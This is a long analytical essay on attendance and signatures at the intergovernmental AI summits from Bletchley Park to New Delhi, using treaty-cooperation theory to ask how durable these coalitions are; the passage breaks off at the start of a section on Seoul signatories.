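# Who attends intergovernmental AI safety meetings, who stays away, and what this shows about how long coalitions last

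## What attendance at a summit can and cannot show

The AI summit series, a set of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups such as charities and campaigners. Each summit has produced a declaration that is not legally binding. The first meetings dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and later hosts widened the subject. The United Nations now runs a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

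Hosts and reporters usually say how many governments came to a summit and how many signed. It is harder to tell whether either figure is good evidence that the group will hold together, partly because of how the summits work. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* is the source for the dates of the first three meetings below, and the reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026* is the source for most of the final texts.

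| Meeting | Date | Host | Entry | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Closed, by invitation | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | By invitation; leaders met online | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Invited delegations, with a week of side events | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
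| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Invited delegations, with doors open to the public | New Delhi Declaration |

### What the host controls

The summit series has no charter, no membership rules and no permanent secretariat to handle logistics and keep records between meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, describes how the host draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and decides what the meeting should produce. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley, while France planned for more than 90 countries in Paris. That increase reflects a different guest list more than any change in how many governments care about AI.

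A summit's focus also changes with its host. France chose to shift from the safety focus of the first two summits to open innovation, sustainability and inclusion, according to a member of the French steering committee writing in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*. India, whose summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), highlighted its own AI strategy. So a government may sign one year and refuse the next because the text has changed, even if its own view has not.

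Little carries over between summits except what the next host takes up. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that in mid-2026 the Swiss communications office was still settling the format, date and scope of the 2027 summit. The people attending also change. Singh and Cuéllar (2026) introduce Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, as one of very few people to have attended all four summits.

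### Six things that "taking part" can mean

A country that "took part" in a summit may have been invited, attended, sent a senior representative, joined the closed sessions, signed the final text or later followed it. Some of these are true without the others often enough that the distinctions matter.

The host alone decides whom to invite, so an absent government may have declined or may not have been invited. Velasco and colleagues distinguish delegations that only observe from those that speak in the discussions and those that help to negotiate the text. Hosts publish participant lists to show whom they expected or recorded, but these lists do not usually show which role each delegation played.

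The seniority of the person a government sends is a rough sign of how much priority it gives a summit. Some governments send a head of state and others a lower-level official, and Velasco and colleagues warn that this mixture creates tension and signals uneven commitment. Unlike the G20 and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, the AI summits don't set a clear expectation that leaders will attend, so a junior delegate may mean that the government is indifferent or may mean that the minister had a scheduling conflict.

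Access matters because some of the business is done in smaller meetings. At Bletchley, all the invited governments met at ministerial level on the first day. On the second day, leaders from a subset of those governments agreed a further statement, on safety testing. Seoul repeated the arrangement, with the same leaders' group meeting online. A government could therefore attend both summits and sign the Bletchley Declaration without taking part in the leaders' agreements.

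A signature on a summit declaration is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. At New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still signed the main declaration. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported both facts, and that India held the text back for a day to gather more signatories. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American signature as possible support for voluntary cooperation, which is consistent with continued opposition to anything formal.

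It is hardest to observe whether signatories keep their commitments. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reports that the New Delhi Declaration has no mechanism for tracking its voluntary commitments, and Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reported concern about poor follow-through from earlier summits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track the commitments itself. This would show which commitments are unmet, but a non-profit cannot make signatories fulfil them.

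Suppose an invented country, Norvia, is invited to a summit, and its president attends the closed leaders' session. Norvia then declines to sign the declaration because its foreign ministry dislikes a paragraph on energy use. Six months later its parliament passes a law requiring AI companies to test their systems before release, which is more than the declaration called for. An attendance count includes Norvia, a list of signatories omits it, and newspapers still describe it as the country that refused, even though it did more about safety than most of the governments that signed.

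### Counting signatories, and counting the ones that stay

Sources disagree even on the number of signatories. For New Delhi, DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) gives 89 "countries and international organizations", while *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives 90, made up of 88 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for rural development. For Bletchley, the figure 28 can mean 27 invited countries plus the European Union, or the same 27 countries plus Britain. For Paris, Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* gives 58 countries and a few organisations, while *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives 61 countries. Late signatures could explain the difference, as could counting some organisations as countries.

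Countries and organisations should be counted separately, with the European Union as an organisation and the host as a country. Each total also needs a date, because governments can sign after a meeting closes.

With clean lists it becomes possible to ask about coalition durability: the degree to which the same members keep attending, keep signing texts of similar substance, and do what they signed. Retention measures one part of this. It is the share of one text's signatories that also sign a later text:

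retention = (countries that signed both texts) ÷ (countries that signed the earlier text)

Suppose 20 countries sign one declaration and 60 sign the next, but only 15 of the original 20 are among the 60. Journalists would report that signatures had tripled, but retention is only 75 per cent. If the five countries that did not sign again are home to the leading AI companies, the coalition has lost most of what made it useful.

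A host can lower retention by not inviting a country, even if that country hasn't changed its mind. A host can also raise retention by asking countries to agree to less. Perfect retention between a demanding text and an empty one would be poor evidence that a coalition had lasted, so a coalition counts as durable only if the texts are also similar in substance.

### Why wide agreements tend to be shallow

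Political scientists faced the same difficulty with treaties in the 1990s. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaty promises and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disputed what followed from it. They imagined a school board member who supports spending cuts and doubts that they harm school music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has kept up its funding, and she counts about equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they picked ones they could easily keep.

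The board member failed to measure how difficult the commitments were. Downs and colleagues call this depth in treaties, and define it as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The same definition applies to summit declarations. A promise to open a testing institute is deep for a government that had no such plan, but requires no change from a government that opened one last year.

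Their model explains why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The only protection is the threat that the other side will raise its own tariffs. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation. Even if each can threaten to retaliate for ever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 per cent. On this reasoning, a declaration with no penalty can hold only where breaking it brings little gain. It can still be useful when governments only need to settle on the same definitions or reporting format, because no one gains by deviating.

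In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumed that every signatory keeps its word and asked which countries would sign. No outside authority can make a country join an international agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members prefer staying to leaving. In the simplest version of the model, all countries are alike, and each one that acts bears a cost and produces the same benefit for every country, member or not. Acting is worthwhile for members only if their number exceeds the cost divided by the benefit to each country, and the coalition stops growing at the first whole number above that ratio.

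Applied to five invented countries and three invented agreements, the rule gives the following.

| What the agreement demands | Cost to each member | Benefit to every country from each member | Members out of five | Total gain | Total gain if all five joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More | 14 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| A great deal | 15 | 10 | 2 | 70 | 175 |

In the bottom row, two members each receive 20 and pay 15, which leaves them 5. A third country already receives 20 without paying. If it joined, it would receive 30 and pay 15, leaving it with only 15, so it stays out. Neither member wants to leave, because the other would then be acting alone at a loss and would stop, and both would end with nothing. In the top row, benefits exceed costs by so little that all five countries are needed, and any country that leaves ends the cooperation and loses its own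 gain. Costs rise from row to row, but benefits rise faster, and the coalition shrinks as the ratio of cost to benefit falls. Barrett gives an extreme case in which 150 countries can all cooperate, although acting costs each of them 149 and full cooperation leaves each only 1 better off.

The same table supports the case for small groups. Two countries under the demanding agreement produce a total gain of 70, against 5 from the universal one, even though they leave more undone. Barrett (2002) later qualified this in *Consensus Treaties*, which relaxed the assumption about how rationally countries behave and found that they will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is narrow and deep.

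Counting members also hides how unequal they are. Gilligan (2004) notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but these accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. He argues that broad membership conflicts with deep commitments only under certain conditions, chiefly when every member must adopt the same level of policy. AI looks more like the ozone case than like Barrett's model of identical countries, since a handful of companies build the most advanced systems and a few governments have jurisdiction over them.

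The best broad test comes from environmental law. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, examined more than 200 global treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified, monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, and offers of financial or technical help raised participation substantially. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a summit text to include some monitoring. However, the study covers only treaties that governments concluded. Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never have produced a treaty, which is close to the selection problem that Downs and colleagues had raised.

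### Whether a shallow group can deepen

A wide group that asks little of its members today may ask more later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object, and Downs and colleagues connect that change with the deeper trade commitments that members accepted at the same time. On climate, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, wondered whether 195 states had reached consensus on the Paris Agreement because it asked very little of them, but still thought it worth having as a beginning. On a smaller scale, governments at the Seoul AI summit secured promises from companies to present their risk management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

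*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the trade regime, raises the possibility that taking in more members can also make an organisation less able to promote cooperation, because it works by consensus. In the trade regime, commitments deepened as enforcement grew stronger. Nothing comparable has happened in the AI series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update to the earlier memo, still found informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat after four summits.

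### The two-track proposal

The original memo of February 2025 proposed two separate tracks to get both depth and breadth. Track 1 would be a small group negotiating on advanced AI, with entry based on criteria such as national AI capability, jurisdiction over the companies building leading systems, expert talent, and regulation in place or under way. Velasco and colleagues listed fifteen countries as possible members (Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States), plus the European Union. They also wanted the leading AI companies to attend, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring together a much wider set of countries to discuss uses of AI in the public interest.

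The core members would hold power because they would set the Track 1 agenda and choose each host from among themselves two years ahead. Political declarations would concentrate on their track. Three successive hosts would plan together, and a small semi-permanent staff would keep the records. The memo's contributors include Britain's joint lead negotiator for Seoul and two Google DeepMind employees, so some of its support comes from people close to institutions that would have a seat.

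Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that starting with a core group and admitting others in sequence can greatly reduce the trade-off between how many states join and how much they commit to. They evaluated this claim against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. But their earlier article had suggested keeping out states that would often need to break the rules, while the memo's criteria select mainly for capability. These two standards can conflict. The United States qualifies for Track 1 on any measure of capability, but its delegation head at New Delhi rejected global governance outright.

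The most obvious objection to a core is that it leaves out almost every country. Its fifteen members are fewer than a tenth of the UN's 193, and none is from Africa or Latin America. Of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list, 13 would be left out of the core, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Switzerland would be left out too, and since only core members could host, it could not have been chosen for 2027. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even now only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. Velasco and colleagues expected complaints about "a small club of rich countries" and replied that countries with fewer resources already have a voice in global institutions dealing with AI more broadly. That does little to help a government that wants a say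 on frontier AI in particular, because Track 2 would not negotiate the text.

The July 2026 update renewed the proposal anyway, on the ground that growing public engagement should not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. By then the excluded states had another forum. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes the UN dialogue as a deliberately open platform, which a General Assembly resolution created along with an independent scientific panel. Supporters of a core group can point to Geneva as the place for everyone else, while critics can ask why the rules for the most powerful systems should not be negotiated there too.

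## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a small invited meeting that included China

Britain fixed the size of the first summit before it had settled who would come. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of guidance pages, limited attendance to around 100 participants to keep "a small and focused discussion". Officials wanted countries, academics, companies and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the summit as the prime minister's representative, added that the venue was small. He warned of "very tough decisions about invitations", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, with places going roughly to cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said that corporate places would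 go only to companies "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them.

Britain also considered its security interests in choosing whom to invite, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), a minister's written answer to a member of Parliament. The member had asked whether the government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, but Scully did not say.

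The public learned late who would attend. On 23 October, Byline Times (2023) asked why the government would not say who was coming. The official participant list is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened.

### The 120 names on the list

The UK government listed 27 governments besides its own, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry and related organisations and 7 multilateral bodies. With one person from each, the total would be 120, already above the limit of about 100 people. About 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). If every body on the list sent someone, at most about 30 could have sent more than one person.

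Three regions with well over a third of the world's population had few places.

| Category | Total | Africa | Latin America | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, without Britain | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil | India |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | National University of Córdoba | None |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | Rise Networks | None | None |
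| Multilateral bodies | 7 | None | None | None |

About three-quarters of the 46 academic and civil society bodies are British or American. Seventeen are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes. Others are state bodies, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or think tanks, such as RAND and Brookings. Perhaps six do much campaigning: the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Future of Life Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. That count depends slightly on where one draws the line between research and campaigning, but it would be small in any case. The list includes no trade unions.

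Half of the 40 industry bodies have their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, including 18 large established firms. Clifford's test explains the invitations to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building the most powerful models in 2023, but not those to Sony, Salesforce, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace or the German defence start-up Helsing. The organisers either relaxed the test or had other, unpublished reasons for inviting some companies.

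The list is also a less reliable record of attendance than it looks. In November 2023, another ministerial answer, *AI Safety Summit* (Bhatti, 2023), described it as a list of the organisations that attended. Two months later, Bhatti (2024), in *AI Safety Summit*, said it showed who had confirmed beforehand, and promised a more detailed list once officials had dealt with data protection rules. *Scaling the summit*, an account by FCDO Services, a government agency whose staff volunteered at the event, counts nine international organisations present, two more than the list.

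### The open letter

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and a "missed opportunity" that had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. They also argued that the agenda dwelt on speculative risks from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules, when algorithms were already firing workers and profiling loan applicants.

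The signatories named in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* include the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, along with its European counterpart and the American federation AFL-CIO. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International also signed the letter, as did Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute were unusual in being both signatories and on the summit's guest list.

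In its defence, the UK government argued that people could contribute without attending. In a summary of its consultations, updated the day after the letter, it counted 24 outside events and said it had engaged with hundreds of people and organisations. It had also argued that existing international bodies were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and mass automation, and that the summit should not duplicate their work.

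The consultations are a fair answer to the criticism that the organisers ignored people outside the meeting, but a weak answer to the criticism that they excluded them. Officials chose what to pass on from the consultations, and their summary mixed views that many participants held with points that only one had made. They also described the partnerships behind the events as a way to hear "domestic voices", which did little to answer critics in Africa or South Asia.

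Some participants in the summit made a similar complaint, though they had less reason than the letter's signatories to resent the guest list. Seven organisations and five individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote in AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues* that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI. They also wrote that governments needed to hear more from outside the Global North.

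The agenda was a little broader than the letter suggested. One of the four first-day roundtables on risk dealt with AI's effects on society. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported that existing systems threatened democracy, human rights and equality, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The other three covered misuse, unexpected leaps in capability and loss of control.

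### Two lists of 28 that do not match

With Britain added, the participant list has 28 countries. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also has 28, plus the European Union, but they are not the same 28. The participant list includes New Zealand, which was not among the original countries under the Declaration, and omits Chile, which is under the Declaration.

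Chile may have confirmed after officials closed the list, and New Zealand may have stayed away or attended without endorsing the text. Neither document shows what happened, but according to a note under the Declaration, New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The number of signatory countries is therefore 28 or 29 depending on the date, and a retention figure based on today's list would include New Zealand even though it joined five months after the Seoul summit.

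The word "signatory" needs care here because the Declaration has no signatures. It lists 28 countries and the EU under the words "The countries represented were", while ministers told Parliament that 28 governments had signed (UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the statement). In practice, being represented and signing meant the same thing, since the countries attending agreed the Declaration on the first day. But a government that attended and disagreed would have had no obvious place in the list.

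The Declaration required little of its signatories. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to identify risks together, build policies suited to each country while accepting that national approaches would differ, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024. Africanews (2023) reported that Britain had scaled back earlier ideas, such as a new regulatory body, because other governments showed little enthusiasm. The text is shallow by the definition of depth that Downs and colleagues use, so the fact that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil all accepted it is weak evidence of what they would accept in a more demanding agreement.

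It was still the first joint statement that these governments had made on the risks of frontier AI.

### Which leaders came

Eleven days before the summit, Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau would not attend, and that Emmanuel Macron and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had not decided. Of the G7 leaders, only Italy's Giorgia Meloni joined Sunak at Bletchley. The delegations below varied in rank. Wissing's name comes from plans that Bloomberg reported in October.

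| Delegation | Representative | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Prime minister |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission |
| United Nations | António Guterres | Secretary-general |
| United States | Kamala Harris | Vice-president, for the second day |
| Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong, by video | Prime minister |
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne | Industry minister |
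| Germany | Volker Wissing | Digital minister |
| China | Wu Zhaohui | Vice-minister of science and technology |

Counting only the leaders who travelled to Bletchley Park is unreliable because it leaves out Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Lee would take part virtually, while his communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the roundtable on loss of control.

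Governments gave few public reasons for sending someone junior. In Israel's case, Bloomberg's sources said Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had planned to attend until the war in Gaza made it unlikely. The war also put von der Leyen's visit in doubt, though she did attend. Neither case reflected what Israel or the EU thought about AI.

When asked whether Sunak felt snubbed by the absences, his spokesperson replied "No, not at all", LBC's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023) reported. Politico, quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, said the lack of famous names hinted at "an uncomfortable reality" for Sunak's team. The political scientist Anand Menon told Bloomberg that attendance mattered because Britain was too small a market to set global rules alone. After the event, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written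 for the Institute for Government, counted Harris and von der Leyen among the successes.

The leaders' absences made little difference to the Declaration. Bloomberg had already seen a draft with language on catastrophic harm, and officials aimed to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the meeting. Leaders who stayed away missed the publicity and the private conversations, but their officials had already done the negotiating. The rank of the person a government sent to Bletchley is therefore better evidence of how visible it wanted its support to be than of whether it supported the text.

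### The argument over inviting China

Britain invited China because it is one of the leading countries in AI, an argument that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, made and Downing Street repeated. Elon Musk, who attended, called Chinese involvement "essential", as Gill noted. The timing was awkward because a series of security disputes had already strained relations, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act (AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* covered the decision).

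Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, was "deeply disturbed" by China's invitation and wrote to him a week before the summit to ask him to withdraw it. She argued in the letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She pointed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have decided the guest list. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics had likened the government's stance to appeasement.

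The two sides were partly answering different questions. Truss's objection is strongest against sharing sensitive material, such as security test methods or results. It is weaker against discussing risks that Chinese developers could also create, since leaving China out would not stop it from building the systems. Cleverly's argument shows why a text on frontier AI would be incomplete without China, but not that a Chinese signature would change what Chinese companies do. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the opening, concluded that Britain could use the summit to assert itself in AI governance if it handled China delicately.

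Beijing had accepted its invitation, but LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reported that, a week before the meeting, the prime minister could not be "100% certain" that China would attend. Downing Street declined to comment on reports that Britain had invited President Xi Jinping after first inviting a more junior figure. China sent Wu, with officials from the foreign ministry and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters.

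### What China joined and what it did not

China took a full part in the first day. Wu spoke at the opening plenary, and his delegation called for developing countries to have a greater say in AI governance, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in capability. China also agreed to the Declaration.

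Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. Reuters and VOA reported that it did not. The next day, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday. But The Japan Times (2023) noted that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and that Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

Both accounts could be true. Under the programme the UK government published in October, Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts on the second day while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts. Wu may have sat with the ministers while Sunak's group discussed testing. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions among like-minded countries. This is the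 most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Britain declined to say which countries took part.

The separation shows clearly in what each group agreed.

| Outcome | Who agreed | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Support for an international scientific report on frontier AI, 2 November | All countries attending, according to the chair's summary | Yes |
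| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies or company divisions | No |

The governments behind the testing statement were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list but are not among them. Eighteen of the Declaration's 28 countries were outside the testing group, including China, India and every signatory from Africa and Latin America. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain were represented only by the EU.

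The smaller group agreed to more than the larger one. Its governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe and to work towards common testing methods. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. All of this was voluntary, and governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

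For Britain and the United States, the pledge to build public testing capacity mostly restated existing plans. Britain had just launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the United States had announced one of its own.

At Bletchley, a small group agreed to more than a large one, which fits Barrett's model. But the meeting is a poor test of that model, because Britain, as host, decided which countries were in the small group. The Chinese ministry did not say why China had not agreed to the testing plan. China may be missing from the list because Britain kept it out, because it would have refused, or both.

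Participants left the most demanding ideas for later. Several suggested that governments would eventually need to turn voluntary commitments into law. Another proposal was to treat some models as dangerous until their developers prove them safe. The chair's summary recorded an agreement to return to such questions at the next summits, beginning with Seoul, where turnout was lower.

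## Seoul, May 2024: lower turnout, the reasons given, and the pledges signed anyway

By late April 2024, three weeks before the second summit, several guests from Bletchley had decided not to go to Seoul. Reuters published their answers on 29 April in a report that Daily Sabah ran as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). Anonymous sources told Reuters that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend. The table compares what guests told Reuters with what happened in May.

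| Guest | Position in April | Reason given | What happened in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Would not attend | None reported | Prime minister joined online; Canada also attended the ministers' session |
| Netherlands | Would not attend | None reported | Not on the participant list, but signed the ministers' statement |
| European Union | Its three senior technology officials would not attend; someone else might | None reported | European Commission attended; the EU signed all three government texts |
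| Brazil | Undecided | Clash with a G20 event it was hosting that week | Not on the list and did not sign |
| Mozilla | Would not attend | "No specific reason", but it was focusing on Paris | Not on the list |
| Google DeepMind | Welcomed the summit but would not confirm | None reported | Sent a vice-president; Google signed the company pledge |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Declined | An injury that made flying difficult | The list names no individuals |

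Only Brazil and Hinton gave practical reasons for not attending. Brazil cited scheduling and Hinton cited his health, which doesn't show how seriously either took the risks of AI.

No guest blamed the format, although it probably mattered. The first day was an online meeting of leaders, the second a meeting of ministers in Seoul, and the organisers had always called the event a "mini summit". Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* attributed the Canadian and Dutch refusals partly to that label. On 8 November 2023, six days after Bletchley closed, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised a "mini virtual summit" in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), so declining interest among guests was not why the event was small.

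Reuters suggested that the topic had become less of a draw. Attention had moved from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI systems consume, and Reuters doubted that copyright or environmental impact would attract as many famous names. But none of the absent guests complained about the topic, and the hosts had already widened it to include innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. One of the two ministerial sessions dealt with energy, jobs and disinformation. Some critics of Bletchley preferred the wider agenda. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024) describes a London event where many panellists were glad that "safety" had gone from the summit's title, because this left more room for harms that were already happening.

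The remaining reason is that the summit was a low priority, which is the hardest to prove because few guests will admit it. Mozilla came closest to doing so. France had postponed its own summit until 2025, so anyone who could justify only one trip could wait for that larger meeting. Igor Szpotakowski, a researcher in AI law at Newcastle University, told Fast Company that other leaders did not think Britain and South Korea were influential enough. Canada, the Netherlands and the EU gave no public reason in April, so the explanations came from outsiders.

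### Fewer governments and far fewer civil society groups

The Seoul meeting was smaller than Bletchley, as Reuters reported. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is shorter than the Bletchley list in every category.

| Category | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral bodies | 7 | 3 |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
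| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |

All 20 governments had been on the Bletchley list. The eight that dropped off were Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Rwanda was the only African government left, and no Latin American government remained.

The Seoul list is probably more reliable than the Bletchley list, since officials last updated it three weeks after the event, while the Bletchley list dates from the day before. It also agrees with other records. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) names 19 governments at the ministers' session. The only one missing is Italy, which had joined the leaders' text the day before. *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (Philippine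 News Agency, 2024) also gives 19 countries. The UK government's programme for the summit mentions 30, but as countries taking part in the international scientific report on AI safety, so that figure is probably not a count of attendance.

Guests and hosts each caused part of the decline. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts used the same invitation list as Bletchley. If they did so for governments, the eight that were missing chose not to come. But Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote that it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. The hosts must therefore have shortened the list for this group, and its fall from 46 to 9 was mostly their decision.

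Only one of the six or so campaigning groups at Bletchley, the Future of Life Institute, was on the Seoul list. The list again included no trade unions. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that attended both summits, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the lack of union and civil society representation was "still very much present". The leaders in Seoul had promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance.

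Many of those who came were less senior. Germany sent a state secretary and Japan a parliamentary vice-minister, and Switzerland had told Reuters it would send an ambassador. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended the Bletchley meeting, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, represented the company in Seoul. In a China Daily article, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, Yang (2024) listed the absence of chief executives among the reasons to doubt the event.

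Canada took part at a higher rank in Seoul than it had at Bletchley six months earlier, even though Reuters had listed it among the refusals. Justin Trudeau, who had stayed away from Bletchley, joined the online leaders' session in Seoul, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. Joining online took him much less effort than travelling would have, so delegation rank is a poor guide to commitment when comparing an in-person summit with an online one.

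### Eight signatures from governments that were not there

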